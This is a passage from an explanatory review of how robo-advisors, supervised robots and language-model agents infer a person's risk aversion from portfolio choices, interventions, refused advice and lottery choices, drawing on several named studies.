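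The client's risk aversion, θ, can differ from one market state to another. Each time she chooses, she acts on a θ drawn at random from a distribution whose mean is her true θ in that state, so a single choice may be too cautious or too bold. The advisor infers her risk attitude and acts on it for her, trying to maximise her reward as judged by her true θ. It has no risk attitude of its own.

### Reading risk aversion from a portfolio share

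The simulations use the mean-variance objective, which Alsabah and colleagues describe as the most popular framework among robo-advising firms. An investor who holds a portfolio with return X gets

u = E[X] − θ · Var[X]

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely the return spreads around its average. A larger θ means a heavier penalty for uncertainty. (If returns follow a normal distribution, a CARA investor with wealth W makes the same choices as one with θ = αW/2.)

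Suppose she puts a share w of her money into stocks and the rest into a safe asset that pays r. Let m be the expected excess return, which is what stocks pay on average above r, and let σ be the standard deviation of their return. Her objective becomes

u(w) = r + wm − θw²σ²

The slope of this curve is m − 2θwσ². Setting it to zero gives the best share,

w = m / (2θσ²)

and turning the formula round gives θ = m / (2wσ²). With m = 5% and σ = 20% a year, an investor who chooses 25% in stocks has revealed a θ of 2.5, and one who chooses 50% has revealed a θ of 1.25. This only works if each θ leads to a different portfolio. Nobody in the model can borrow to invest, so every investor with a θ below 0.625 would choose 100% stocks, and the advisor could not tell them apart.

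The advisor's estimate is the average of the θ values it has inferred in the current market state. If the client first chooses 25% and then 50%, the estimate is 1.875, and an advisor acting on it would hold 33% in stocks. If she then chooses 25% again, the estimate rises to about 2.08 and the stock share falls to 30%. The third answer moves the estimate a third of the way towards the newly inferred θ, and the tenth would move it a tenth of the way.

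The advisor averages θ rather than the shares, so the first two choices lead to 33% in stocks, even though her shares average 37.5%. The advisor therefore reaches the right portfolio only if her errors cancel out in θ. If they cancelled out in the shares instead, it would give her too cautious a portfolio, however many times it asked.

### When another question is not worth its cost

A wrong portfolio costs the investor θσ²(w − w*)² a year, where w is the share the advisor holds in stocks and w* is the share that suits her best. Because the error is squared, small errors cost her little. If her θ is 2.5 and the advisor holds 30% in stocks when she should have 25%, she loses the equivalent of 0.025% of her money a year. If a question costs her 0.08%, the figure Alsabah and colleagues use, even an answer that revealed her θ exactly would take more than three years to pay for itself. If the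 advisor were holding 50%, she would lose 0.625% a year, and the same answer would pay for itself within seven weeks.

In practice each answer contains an error, so the value of another question depends on how much its answer improves the average. Suppose the errors in θ have a standard deviation of 1 and the market will stay in the same state for ten years. After n answers, the expected loss over the ten years is roughly 1%/n. A fourth answer reduces it by about 0.083%, which is just worth the 0.08%. A fifth reduces it by only 0.05%, so the advisor should stop at four. With two years left instead of ten, the expected loss is only 0.2%/n, and the advisor should stop at two.

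Alsabah and colleagues propose a simpler algorithm. A designer fixes a number of questions, C, for each market state. The advisor asks every period until it has C answers for the current state, and after that it always chooses for itself in that state. For their theorem, C depends on how erratic the investor is and how precise the estimate must be, but not on the cost κ, even though the trade-off is about that cost.

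### Convergence and calibration

Alsabah and colleagues compare their advisor with an omniscient one that knows the client's true θ from the start. They prove that, with high probability, their advisor does almost as well as the omniscient one in all but a limited number of periods. That number grows polynomially, rather than exponentially, with the number of market states and the accuracy required. Some of these periods may come late, because the advisor has to start asking again if a market state first appears in, say, the ninth year.

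To see how fast the advisor might learn in practice, the model was calibrated with business-cycle dates, five years of prices for the S&P 500 share index, and return forecasts from the investment company Vanguard. The advisor decides once a month. The safe asset pays 0.2% a month, and each state lasts about a year.

| Market state | Expected monthly return on stocks | Standard deviation | Best share in stocks if θ = 5 |
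|---|---|---|---|
| Low volatility | 0.5% | 3% | 33% |
| Medium volatility | 0.875% | 4% | 42% |
| High volatility | 1.25% | 5% | 42% |

The simulated investors have θ values between 2.2 and 8.3, and their choices can reflect a θ up to 3 above or below their true value. The figure for κ assumes that an investor spends an hour a month on her portfolio. At the median US household income, that hour is worth $29.51, or about 0.08% of the average account at the robo-advisor Betterment ($37,500).

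Averaged over 10,000 simulated runs, an advisor that asked only five questions per market state came very close to the omniscient advisor's yearly reward within two years. Its reward was also well above that of an investor acting alone, who chooses every month and incurs κ each time. Asking fewer questions gave better results early on and worse ones later.

Five answers are far too few to determine θ. For an investor this erratic, the theorem's bound allows for more than 20,000 questions per state to give the advisor a 95% chance of finding the right value, in steps of 0.1. If her true θ is 5, the average of five answers will typically be off by about 0.7. But in the medium-volatility market, that error costs her only about 0.003% a month. The simulation shows that an advisor can serve an investor well with a rough estimate of her risk aversion, but it doesn't show that such an estimate is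 good enough for other uses.

For an investor with a θ of 5 in that market, almost three quarters of the advisor's advantage comes from saving her time. When she chooses for herself, she loses about 0.03% a month through her mistakes and 0.08% through the time she spends. This depends heavily on the size of the account, since for someone with $375,000 the hour would cost only 0.008%. It also depends on comparing the advisor with a person who reconsiders her portfolio every month. Someone who chose once and left the money alone would avoid most of the cost. The model also includes no fee for the advisor.

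### An investor who panics in every downturn

Alsabah and colleagues also claim that their simulated advisor earns the investor a higher total reward over five years than she would earn alone, even when choosing is no burden to her, because it corrects her mistakes. She acts on a new error every month, while the advisor acts on an average. The claim is sound as long as her errors largely cancel out in that average.

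An investor whose true θ is 1.25 in every market should hold 50% in stocks when m = 5% and σ = 20%. But whenever the market falls, she panics and chooses 25%. The advisor infers a θ of 2.5 from each of these choices, and averaging them doesn't help because the error is the same every time. In every later downturn, it will put her in 25% stocks without asking, which costs her about 0.31% a year. She would have lost the same amount by choosing for herself, so the advisor saves her time but doesn't correct her mistake.

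Two features of the algorithm make the problem worse. It keeps a separate average for each market state, so her calmer choices in good times are never averaged with her panicky ones. It also asks its questions in the first months of the first downturn, when her panic may be at its height, and never asks again in that state. The calibration could not have revealed any of this, because the simulated errors average out by design and stocks have a positive expected excess return in all three markets.

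Alsabah and colleagues address this only in a footnote, where they say their analysis extends easily to an investor who consistently overestimates or underestimates her risk aversion. That is true if the advisor knows the size of her error. If it knew that she overstates θ by 1.25 in downturns, it could subtract 1.25. But it can't learn that number from her choices in downturns, because they look exactly like those of an investor who really is twice as cautious when markets fall. The model allows for such an investor, since θ can depend on the market state. The advisor would need other evidence, such as an instruction she wrote in calmer times.

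Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019), in *Personalized Robo-Advising*, include this kind of bias in their model. Their client exaggerates her risk aversion after the market has done worse than expected and understates it after a good run. Contacting her more often gives the advisor more current information, but recent returns distort it more, because the market's ups and downs tend to average out over longer periods. They prove that one frequency of contact gives the best match to her true risk aversion, and that this frequency is lower for clients with stronger biases. Similarly, the robo-advisor Wealthfront limited its clients to one change of risk score a month and suggested that anyone who tried to make more than three changes in a year should find another manager.

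Waiting helps with short-lived swings, but probably not with a client who panics throughout a year-long downturn. Capponi and colleagues examine an advisor that resists such a client's wish to sell. They argue that stocks offer a better return for their risk during economic contractions, so a client who cuts back then earns a lower average return per unit of risk. They suggest that keeping the shares fixed through the whole cycle is a sensible middle course. An advisor that does this no longer follows the risk attitude the client expresses. It may still follow her true one, depending on how much of the change in a downturn is error. Capponi and colleagues assume that a person's true risk aversion also rises in bad times, so not all of the change is error.

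### Why not use a questionnaire?

Most robo-advisors measure risk tolerance with an online questionnaire. Wealthfront, for example, asked new clients how they would react to a large fall in the market. Alsabah and colleagues give several reasons to distrust the answers. People feel the emotions of a loss only when they lose money. In experiments by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people tolerated more risk when the stakes were hypothetical than when they were real. Survey answers are also noisy. When two other researchers gave the same investors six standard questionnaires, the scores correlated only weakly.

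The first of these reasons doesn't fit well with the rest of the model. Alsabah and colleagues criticise questionnaires on the grounds that a good measure should capture a person's emotional reaction to a real loss, but their model treats stress and passing emotions as mistakes that the advisor should average away. Both positions are defensible, but an advisor has to adopt one before it can estimate the panicking investor's θ.

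Later evidence also seems to weaken the case against questionnaires. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people who had answered more than once. They estimated that reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error, was 0.61 for questions about how willing people are to take risks, but only 0.25 for behavioural measures, in which people choose between gambles or play a risky game. For behavioural measures about investment, it was 0.33.

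Averaging over more choices can solve the problem of low reliability, but it might not bring a person's choices into line with her answers. The two kinds of measure hardly agree, with a correlation of about 0.1 or less, and differences in reliability explained very little of the pattern of agreement between measures. The two may be measuring different things. The behavioural measures were mostly short tasks, though, and choosing a portfolio for one's own savings may reveal something more stable.

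### Risk aversion in real accounts

Recent work on advisors that learn is still mostly theoretical. In Wang and Wong's *PreFER* (2026), the client rates proposed investments instead of choosing a portfolio. The advisor proposes an investment, the client scores how well it suits her, and the advisor adjusts its estimate of her risk aversion before proposing another. Refusing a proposal gives a cruder version of the same signal. Wang and Wong show that one error-free score, plus whether the proposal was too cautious or too bold, is enough to identify a CARA investor's risk-aversion coefficient. They also prove that, with noisy scores, the chance of an acceptable proposal approaches one as the rounds continue, but they do not test the method with real clients. *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data* (2025) recovers risk aversion from the portfolio holdings of simulated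 investors.

Economists have estimated risk aversion from real accounts, though without an advisor that acts on the results. *Risk Preferences and Efficiency of Household Portfolios* (Capponi and Zhang, 2020) used the monthly holdings of 37,108 households at a large discount brokerage between 1991 and 1996. Most of the portfolios carried more risk than their expected return required, so no value of θ would have made them the best choice. Capponi and Zhang assigned each one the θ of the nearest efficient portfolio. The estimates rose when the market became more volatile, which would happen if investors panicked, but also if their risk aversion really did depend on the market.

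They also found that wealthier and more financially literate investors appeared more risk averse, contrary to earlier studies. They attribute this to better diversification, which makes these investors' portfolios less volatile and raises the θ that the formula assigns. If so, the estimate partly measures skill at diversifying. A robo-advisor that offers only well-diversified portfolios would avoid this problem.

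It would not avoid confusion about beliefs. The formula θ = m / (2wσ²) uses the advisor's figure for m, but the client chooses according to her own. If she expects stocks to beat the safe asset by only 2.5% a year, her 25% share implies a θ of 1.25, half of what the advisor infers. Egan, MacKay and Yang (2021), in *What Drives Variation in Investor Portfolios?*, a working paper revised in 2024, found that such differences are large. They studied about 70,000 American workplace retirement plans from 2009 to 2019 and estimated that differences in expectations explain twice as much of the variation in holdings as differences in risk aversion. In 2019, participants at the truck maker Rivian and the sweet maker Jelly Belly had similar estimated risk aversion, 3.5 and 3.3. Those at Rivian expected a return of 8.09% from a large US share fund, and those at Jelly Belly expected 4.45% from the same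 fund. (These coefficients are on a different scale from the θ of Alsabah and colleagues.)

Egan and colleagues separated the two by looking at fees, because a fee reduces the return by a known amount, whatever the investor believes about the market. In the one-asset formula, an extra fee of f lowers the best share by f/(2θσ²), which does not depend on m. Suppose two investors both hold 25% in stocks, but one has a θ of 2.5 and expects an excess return of 5%, while the other has a θ of 1.25 and expects 2.5%. If the fee rises by half a percentage point, the first should cut her share to 22.5% and the second to 20%. A robo-advisor could use the same method by asking its clients to choose under different fees, provided they notice the difference.

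By contrast, the most detailed recent estimates suggest that differences in beliefs about returns matter little. In *The Cross-Section of Household Preferences* (2021, revised 2025), Calvet, Campbell and colleagues fitted a model of lifetime saving and investing to Swedish administrative records of household wealth from 1999 to 2007. They found an average coefficient of relative risk aversion of 7.5, with a standard deviation of 0.97. Letting expectations about returns vary between households hardly improved the fit, while forcing all households to have the same preferences made it drastically worse. The two studies use different models and different people, so it is hard to say which result would hold for a robo-advisor's clients.

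Both studies estimate θ from grouped data rather than from one person's decisions. Egan and colleagues used the combined holdings of each retirement plan. Calvet and colleagues sorted households into 4,264 groups, because unmodeled events in a single household's life would otherwise distort the estimates. An advisor that has only five answers from one client cannot average over a group.

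## Learning caution from interventions and refused advice

A robo-advisor has to interrupt its client to ask which portfolio she would choose. Other systems get evidence about a user's caution without asking, when the user takes over or rejects their suggestions. This evidence comes from the task itself, so nobody has to invent options for the user. But users mostly react when something bothers them, and the system has to work out what it was.

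### A supervisor's safe set

McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, considered one person who supervises several robots at once, such as a fleet of delivery vehicles. The robots avoid most obstacles by themselves but occasionally fail to notice one, and then the supervisor has to step in. She can't see what a robot has detected, so she also steps in when a robot that has noticed the obstacle gets closer than she likes. McPherson and colleagues call these needless interventions false positives and wanted to reduce them by having the robots turn away before the supervisor becomes alarmed.

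Their method relies on the robot's safe set, the states from which it can still avoid a collision. A state includes the robot's heading as well as its position, because a robot driving towards a wall is in more danger than one driving alongside it. To find the safe set, an engineer first gives every state a payoff, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative numbers inside the obstacle. The value function V(x) is then the lowest payoff the robot would reach from state x if it steered as well as possible while disturbances such as wind pushed it in the worst direction. If V(x) is 0.5, the robot can stay at least half a unit clear of obstacles even under the worst disturbances. The safe set consists of all states where V(x) is at least zero, since from any other state the worst disturbances could force a collision. A standard safety controller lets the robot follow any route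 inside this set and steers it away at the boundary.

McPherson and colleagues assume that the supervisor makes a similar judgement in her head. She may be wrong about how the robots move, which gives her a different value function. She may also want extra clearance, which they represent as a margin, μ. She steps in when her own value function falls to μ, with some random error.

The margin, μ, is the closest thing in this model to a risk attitude. A supervisor may step in early because they think the robots turn sluggishly or because they want more clearance, but only the second reason reflects greater caution. Even μ is a rough substitute for a risk attitude, because the value function depends on the worst possible outcome, regardless of how likely it is.

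### Estimating the margin from three interventions

Suppose the system knows the supervisor's value function and has seen her step in at p states, x₁ to x_p. The most likely margin is the average value at those states, and the most likely size of her error comes from their variance:

μ̂ = (1/p) · Σ V(x_j)

σ̂² = (1/p) · Σ (V(x_j) − μ̂)²

McPherson and colleagues simulated robots that moved at a constant speed of 3 and could turn at most 1 radian per unit of time, so their tightest circle had a radius of 3. In a hypothetical example, such a robot approaches a round obstacle with a radius of 1. The supervisor steps in three times, once when the robot is heading straight for the obstacle's centre and twice when it is heading slightly to one side. The value at each state is the clearance the robot would have if it turned away as tightly as possible from then on.

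| Robot's path | Distance ahead when she steps in | Value if the maximum turning rate is 1 | Value if it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at the centre | 4.6 | 1.49 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 to one side | 3.6 | 1.02 | 0.43 |
| 1 to one side | 2.8 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Mean, μ̂ | | 1.13 | 0.51 |
| Variance, σ̂² | | 0.068 | 0.003 |

The turning rate the supervisor has in mind is unknown, so McPherson and colleagues calculate a value function for each of several rates and choose the rate that makes her interventions most probable. With the best-fitting μ and σ, the probability density of the interventions is proportional to 1/σ̂^p, so the best model is the one in which the values at the interventions vary least. In the example, the lower turning rate makes the three interventions nearly 100 times as probable as the true rate does. The supervisor seems to think that the robot turns half as sharply as it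 can, and to want about half a unit of clearance on top of that. A robot that allowed for both would start to turn about 4.5 units from an obstacle straight ahead, compared with about 2.6 for the standard controller.

When interventions are noisy, this way of choosing between models is probably biased towards those in which the robot turns slowly and has to keep further away. In such models, the same change in distance changes the value less. Moving from 4.5 to 3.5 units away lowers the value by 0.80 at the true turning rate but by only 0.55 at the lower one. The values therefore vary less for the same erratic timing by the supervisor.

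### Eleven supervisors and their robots

McPherson and colleagues recruited 12 people and report results for 11. Each participant first drove a simulated robot for a minute to learn how it moved. They then watched scenes in which a robot drove towards an obstacle and decided when to step in. These interventions provided the data for the learned safe set.

In the main task, participants supervised teams of robots crossing a screen with ten obstacles. A robot noticed and avoided an obstacle 80% of the time. Otherwise, the participant had to remove the obstacle before the robot hit it. The team scored points for completed trips and lost points for crashes. Removing an obstacle lost the team half as many points as a crash and made a new obstacle appear elsewhere, so participants had good reason not to remove every obstacle.

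Each person worked with three controllers. The standard one used the robot's true turning rate and the true size of the obstacles. The learned one used that person's estimated safe set. The conservative one used the true turning rate but treated every obstacle as twice its real size.

| Controller | Earlier interventions inside its safe set, of 440 | False positives per trial | Share of the standard controller's |
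|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 397 | 12.54 | 100% |
| Learned | 220 (expected) | 7.31 | 58% |
| Conservative | 115 | 4.68 | 37% |

The learned safe set reduced needless interventions by about 42% compared with the standard controller, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0328). The model also predicted the size of the reduction fairly well. If a participant had stepped in at a state that a controller classifies as safe, a robot using that controller would continue through the state and alarm her again. Based on a count of such states, the model predicted that the learned controller would produce 55% as many needless interventions as the standard one (a 45% reduction), and the conservative controller 29% as many.

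The learned controller cannot remove all false positives because it turns away at the supervisor's average threshold, and she intervenes earlier than that about half the time. McPherson and colleagues point out that turning away two standard deviations sooner would avoid more than 97% of the states where she had intervened.

The results give much weaker support to the idea that robots need to learn each supervisor's own margin. The conservative controller, which learned nothing about any supervisor, produced fewer false positives than the learned one, but the difference was not significant. The learned controller's expected advantage was shorter detours, and 9 of the 11 participants got them. But participants did not prefer it to the conservative controller, and they did not trust it significantly more than the standard one. A designer who only wanted fewer interruptions could have doubled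 the size of the obstacles instead of learning each supervisor's margin.

These robots come closer to adopting a person's caution than the cup-stacking arm or the robo-advisor did, because they plan their own routes with her margin. But this planning is designed to demand less of her attention, and she was watching throughout the experiment. The robots would fully adopt her caution if they kept the same distance from obstacles when unsupervised. An engineer could easily arrange this, since the learned safe set depends on only two stored numbers, a turning rate and a margin.

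### Why the margins grow

A participant in this experiment could remove the obstacle to show that a robot had come too close, but she had no way to show that it had taken a needlessly long detour. The robots could therefore learn from her that they were taking too much risk, but not that they were being too careful.

The method has a similar bias built in. McPherson and colleagues assume that no supervisor wants the robots to leave the set that is truly safe, and that nobody overestimates how sharply they can turn. In the experiment, they enforced this by excluding anyone whose learned safe set would have let robots closer to obstacles than the standard controller did. The restriction is sensible, because a robot that copied an overconfident supervisor would crash. It also means that the robots can only add to the distance that physics requires. (People did sometimes wait longer than the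 standard controller would have, in 43 of the 440 interventions.)

The bias could get worse if a system kept learning while it worked. Suppose a supervisor's threshold for stepping in averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the robots have learned to turn away at 0.5. If a robot has noticed the obstacle, she will now step in only when her threshold is above 0.5, and on those occasions it averages 0.58. A system that took this as her new margin would turn away at 0.58, the next set of interventions would average about 0.64, and the margin would keep growing although she had become no more cautious. McPherson and colleagues avoid this by collecting their data beforehand, in scenes where the robot is heading for the obstacle. A system that learns while it works could give more weight to interventions with robots that had failed to notice the obstacle, because those would still average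 0.5.

### Evidence that a robot is too careful

The obvious correction is to learn from the times when the supervisor does not intervene. Suppose a robot passes an obstacle with a lowest value of 0.3 and she lets it continue. With the same standard deviation of 0.1, she would do this only about 2% of the time if her margin were 0.5, but half the time if it were 0.3. A single pass without intervention is therefore over 20 times as probable under the smaller margin. The robot can try such a pass without real danger, since any positive value means that it can still avoid the obstacle.

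The calculation assumes that she was watching. If she sees only one pass in four, her silence is only about 1.2 times as probable under the smaller margin, so it is very weak evidence. This is a serious limitation for robot teams, where one person supervises many robots so that she doesn't have to watch them all.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, include these silent periods in a general model of interventions. A person watching a robot arm has to decide whether to take over before she sees its next movement, so she relies on what she expects it to do. The probability that she steps in is

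P(step in) = Φ(Q(her action) − E[Q(robot's action)] − c)

where Q measures how good an action is, E is the average over the actions she expects from the robot, c is the effort of stepping in, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. Their example is a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. People are more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic.

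Suppose she thinks the robot has a 20% chance of knocking the jar off and that her own action carries no risk. Breaking a glass jar counts as a loss of 10, dropping a plastic one as a loss of 1, and stepping in as a loss of 1. Stepping in avoids an expected loss of 2 for the glass jar and 0.2 for the plastic one, so she does it about 84% of the time for glass and 21% for plastic. If she trusted the robot more and put the chance of an accident at 2%, she would step in only 21% of the time for the glass jar too.

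The model therefore separates what the person expects of the robot from how bad an accident would be. It assumes she compares average values, so it has no term for her risk attitude. If she is unusually cautious, the learning system has to attribute her frequent interventions to a low opinion of the robot or a higher value on the jar. Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model with ten people who supervised a robot arm as it put a block through a hole in a box. It predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained to classify them. This is good evidence that the model captures when people step in, but not why. The model also assumes that people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do, which the researchers tried to ensure by showing each participant three of the robot's attempts beforehand.

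The formula doesn't limit interventions to dangerous moments. A person should also take over from a slow robot if she could do enough better herself. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) found that people do this. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks. The robot's immediate action was almost equally good at the moments when people took over and the moments when they did not. But people tended to take over after the robot had stopped making progress or had started to lose ground over the preceding steps.

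This qualifies the claim that interventions never reveal excessive caution. If a robot is so cautious that it stops moving, someone will probably take over. But the arms in this study were stuck because they had not learned the task, and the study did not test whether people would hurry a robot hesitating in front of a real hazard. Milder overcaution could also go unnoticed. The conservative robots that McPherson and colleagues tested took longer routes but kept moving, so a supervisor waiting for a stall would never have stepped in.

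Takeovers of this kind would also mislead a system that treats every intervention as a response to danger. Suppose a robot stops six units short of an obstacle and its impatient supervisor takes over to drive it forward. The estimator of McPherson and colleagues would count six units as the distance at which she became alarmed, and the robot would keep even further away next time. To avoid this, the system has to check what she did after taking over, because if she drove towards the obstacle, the robot had been too careful.

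The data for this comparison are often available. The method in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) checks every 0.2 seconds whether the person has taken over, and each time it stores the robot's proposed action and any action the person took. But few methods combine the two kinds of evidence. According to *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), earlier researchers mostly had systems learn from the correction itself and paid little attention to when or why the person made it.

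Even the direction of a correction is imperfect evidence. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections were often worse than both their own demonstrations and the actions of a well-trained robot. Their learning method therefore treats a correction as a hint about what to try, which the robot can abandon if something else works better. A system estimating a person's caution should probably also allow for such errors, since a clumsy swerve may take the robot further from an obstacle than the person intended.

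### Learning when to give advice

People can refuse advice for being too timid as easily as for being too bold, so refusals need not be one-sided in the way safety interventions are. But a system can infer little about the reason from a refusal alone, and it may respond to the refusal without learning anything about how cautious the person is.

Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, designed a system that uses refusals to decide when to speak. It advises an expert who always makes the final decision, such as a loan officer. The system first collects three things: the expert's own decisions on a set of cases, how confident she was in each, and whether she accepted or refused advice that contradicted her. From this it estimates p(a), the probability that she would accept contradictory advice on a given case. It then learns a set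 of simple if-then rules for giving advice by minimising

Σ [p(a) · (1 if the team's decision is wrong) + λ · (1 if the advice contradicts her)]

over all the training cases. The first term gives more weight to cases where she is likely to listen. In the second, λ is the cost of making her reconsider, measured against the cost of a wrong decision.

Suppose the officer and the system disagree on a type of loan application, and the system is right in 80% of these cases. Following its advice avoids a mistake 80% of the time and causes one 20% of the time, a net gain of 0.6. If she accepts such advice 70% of the time, the expected gain is 0.42 per recommendation, so the system should give advice if λ is 0.3 but not if λ is 0.5. If she accepts it only 40% of the time, the expected gain falls to 0.24, so the system should not give advice even if λ is 0.3. The system also never gives advice that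 she is more likely to refuse than accept.

Wolczynski and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, using only simulated decision-makers. One simulated loan officer accepted advice on cases she handled well and refused it where she needed help. On her own, she made mistakes in 22% of cases. A system that always gave advice raised this to 41%, while the selective system learned to withhold advice and left it at 22%. With an officer who accepted advice only where she needed it, the selective system cut mistakes from 23% to 11%, although the system that always advised did slightly better, at 10%. In most of the tests, the selective system had perfect information about when the simulated person would accept advice. With less accurate estimates, it generally still outperformed a competing method, down to an accuracy of 60% to 85% depending on the case.

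The selective system can appear cautious without having any estimate of the user's risk attitude. If a loan officer keeps refusing its suggestions to approve risky loans, it stops making them. But it would also stop suggesting that she reject safe loans if she kept refusing that advice. It 
treats every wrong decision as equally bad, whereas a cautious lender would consider a default much worse than turning away a customer who would have repaid.

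When the system stops giving advice on a type of case, it also stops receiving acceptances and refusals for those cases, so it won't detect if the person it advises changes her mind. Its designers would have to collect new responses.

### An agent that makes resuscitation decisions

A system can learn more from a refusal if the person explains it. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) studied advance care planning, in which people say what medical treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Fifteen people over 40 in Singapore trained an agent based on the language model GPT-4o to make resuscitation decisions for them. They told it what mattered to them in daily life and in their care, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life.

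Each participant then went through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. In each, they decided whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped before seeing the agent's recommendation and reasons. They then said whether they agreed and why, and could tell the agent what else to consider. The agent received these comments and any changed ratings in its prompt for the next scenario. The prompt included only the latest round, and the model's weights did not change.

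Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of the 75 cases, but this overstates how well it predicted their choices. The table of individual choices shows 19 cases in which the agent recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen. In ten, the person disagreed with the recommendation. In the other nine, the person said it matched what they wanted after all. A system that recorded only the final answer would count those nine as successful predictions.

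In 13 of the 19 disagreements, the agent recommended resuscitation for someone who had declined it, and in the other six it recommended against resuscitation for someone who wanted it. When participants disagreed, they said the agent had overlooked things such as their family's feelings, the financial burden or the realistic chance of recovery. Nine of the 15 participants changed at least one stated preference. One woman lowered her ratings for both pain and expense from 5 to 1 after a scenario about long-term dependency.

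It isn't clear that the feedback made the agent more accurate. The agent made 3, 3, 7, 3 and 3 opposite recommendations in the five rounds, but the scenarios changed from round to round, and the study had no agent without feedback for comparison. Sim and colleagues set out to study how people would experience training such an agent, and their study is better evidence about that than about the agent's learning.

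The participants' explanations are the most useful part for inferring a risk attitude. One woman's choice depended on what she believed would happen. She said that unless the agent described how much she would suffer, she would ask for resuscitation because she assumed she would return to normal. She would refuse if she faced being on a tube in intensive care until she died. Another woman chose resuscitation in most of the scenarios, although she knew that it often fails, because she wanted her children to feel that everyone had tried. A system given only her choices might infer that she was willing to gamble on a small chance of survival, when she was thinking mainly about her children's guilt.

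### Telling risk aversion from distrust

A refusal can mislead a system because either risk aversion or doubt about the system's forecast can cause it. Suppose a system recommends a 70% chance of $100 over a sure $50, and the person refuses. She may accept the forecast but be risk averse. With a CARA coefficient of α = 0.02 per dollar, her certainty equivalent for the gamble is about $46, so she prefers the $50. But she may instead be risk neutral and think the real chance is 45%, in which case the gamble is worth $45 to her and she still prefers the $50.

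Many combinations of caution and doubt would have the same result. A person with coefficient α refuses whenever the chance she believes in is below

1 / (1 + exp(−50α))

This is 50% for a risk-neutral person, about 62% for someone with α = 0.01 and about 73% for someone with α = 0.02. Repeating the same offer would not help, as with the driver whose following distance could reflect either her costs or her caution.

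Changing the stakes can help distinguish risk aversion from distrust of the system's forecast. If the system offers a 70% chance of $10 or a sure $5, the person with α = 0.02 values the gamble at about $6.80 and accepts. The risk-neutral person who believes in a 45% chance values it at $4.50 and still refuses. Caution hardly matters at these stakes, since someone with α = 0.02 would accept if she believed the chance was above about 52%, compared with 50% for a risk-neutral person. The system could therefore use small gambles to learn how far a person trusts its forecasts, and then large ones to estimate her risk aversion.

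This depends on CARA, in which people become nearly risk neutral when the stakes are small. Someone with the median parameters that Tversky and Kahneman measured would value the large gamble at about $49 and the small one at about $4.90. She would refuse both, even if she fully believed the 70% figure, and the system would wrongly conclude that she distrusted it. Anyone who evaluates gambles with a coherent risk measure creates the same problem, because dividing all the amounts by ten never changes which option she prefers.

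A better test would keep the stakes the same and change where the probability comes from. The system could offer a draw from a bag that the person can inspect, with 70 winning balls out of 100.

| Person | System's 70% forecast, $100 or a sure $50 | System's 70% forecast, $10 or a sure $5 | Bag with 70 winning balls, $100 or a sure $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.02, trusts the forecast | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
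| Risk neutral, believes the chance is 45% | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| Median prospect-theory parameters, trusts the forecast | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

The bag separates the doubter from the other two, but it would not separate her from someone who dislikes unknown probabilities, like those who avoided the second urn in Ellsberg's thought experiment. That person might think the forecast is roughly right but plan for the possibility that the true chance is only 45%. A system may not need to distinguish the two, because better evidence for its forecast should reassure both.

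Real decisions seldom allow either test. Nobody can offer a patient a resuscitation decision at a tenth of the stakes or replace her prognosis with a draw from a bag of balls. The system could instead ask her what she thinks will happen, or describe the likely suffering and the chances of recovery, as some participants in the study by Sim and colleagues wanted, and see whether she still refuses. It could also use general findings about refusals. Wolczynski and colleagues cite earlier findings that people are less likely to accept contradictory advice when they are confident in their own decision, so a confident refusal may have little to do with risk.

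The harm from misreading the refusal depends on the direction of the mistake. If the system mistakes the doubter for a risk-averse person with α = 0.02, it will choose a sure $30 for her over a fair coin flip for $100, which costs her $20 on average. If it mistakes a risk-averse person for a doubter, it may keep showing her evidence for a forecast she already believes.

Someone who refuses advice because she doubts the system's forecasts may be right. If events that the system gives a 70% chance happen only 45% of the time, she has judged the gamble correctly and the system should correct its forecasts. It can check this against its own record without asking her, and should do so before concluding that she is cautious.

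## A language model that makes lottery choices for a person

Refusals are easier to interpret in lotteries with printed odds because the person does not have to trust anyone's forecast, the outcomes are sums of money, and the choice does not affect anyone's family. If a language model can't learn a risk attitude from these choices, it is unlikely to learn one from restaurant bookings or medical decisions.

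*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) uses lotteries to compare two ways an AI agent can learn a person's preferences. The person can state them in written instructions, or the agent can infer them from her past choices. Instructions can be as precise as the writer likes, while a handful of choices always fits many different preferences. But people leave things out of their instructions. A traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may get one with an extremely long layover because she did not think to rule it out.

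### Thirteen choices or a page of instructions

Ellis and Huang analysed the results of 267 American adults in an online experiment. Participants first chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them in similar lotteries. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their earlier choices. Later they made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would compare these choices with an agent's. Ellis and Huang left out 23 people who had pasted text into their instructions and six whose instructions contained nothing useful.

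For each participant, the researchers set up two agents using Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. One received only her first 13 choices, and the other only her instructions. Each agent then chose one lottery from each of the 13 new pairs. The match rate is the share of these pairs in which the agent picked the same lottery as the participant.

Each participant was paid a fixed $5 plus a bonus equal to the outcome of one lottery. The computer picked at random from four sets of decisions: her own, those of each of the two agents, and those of whichever agent she had asked to act for her. An agent's decision therefore had a 75% chance of determining her bonus, which gave her a good reason to write useful instructions.

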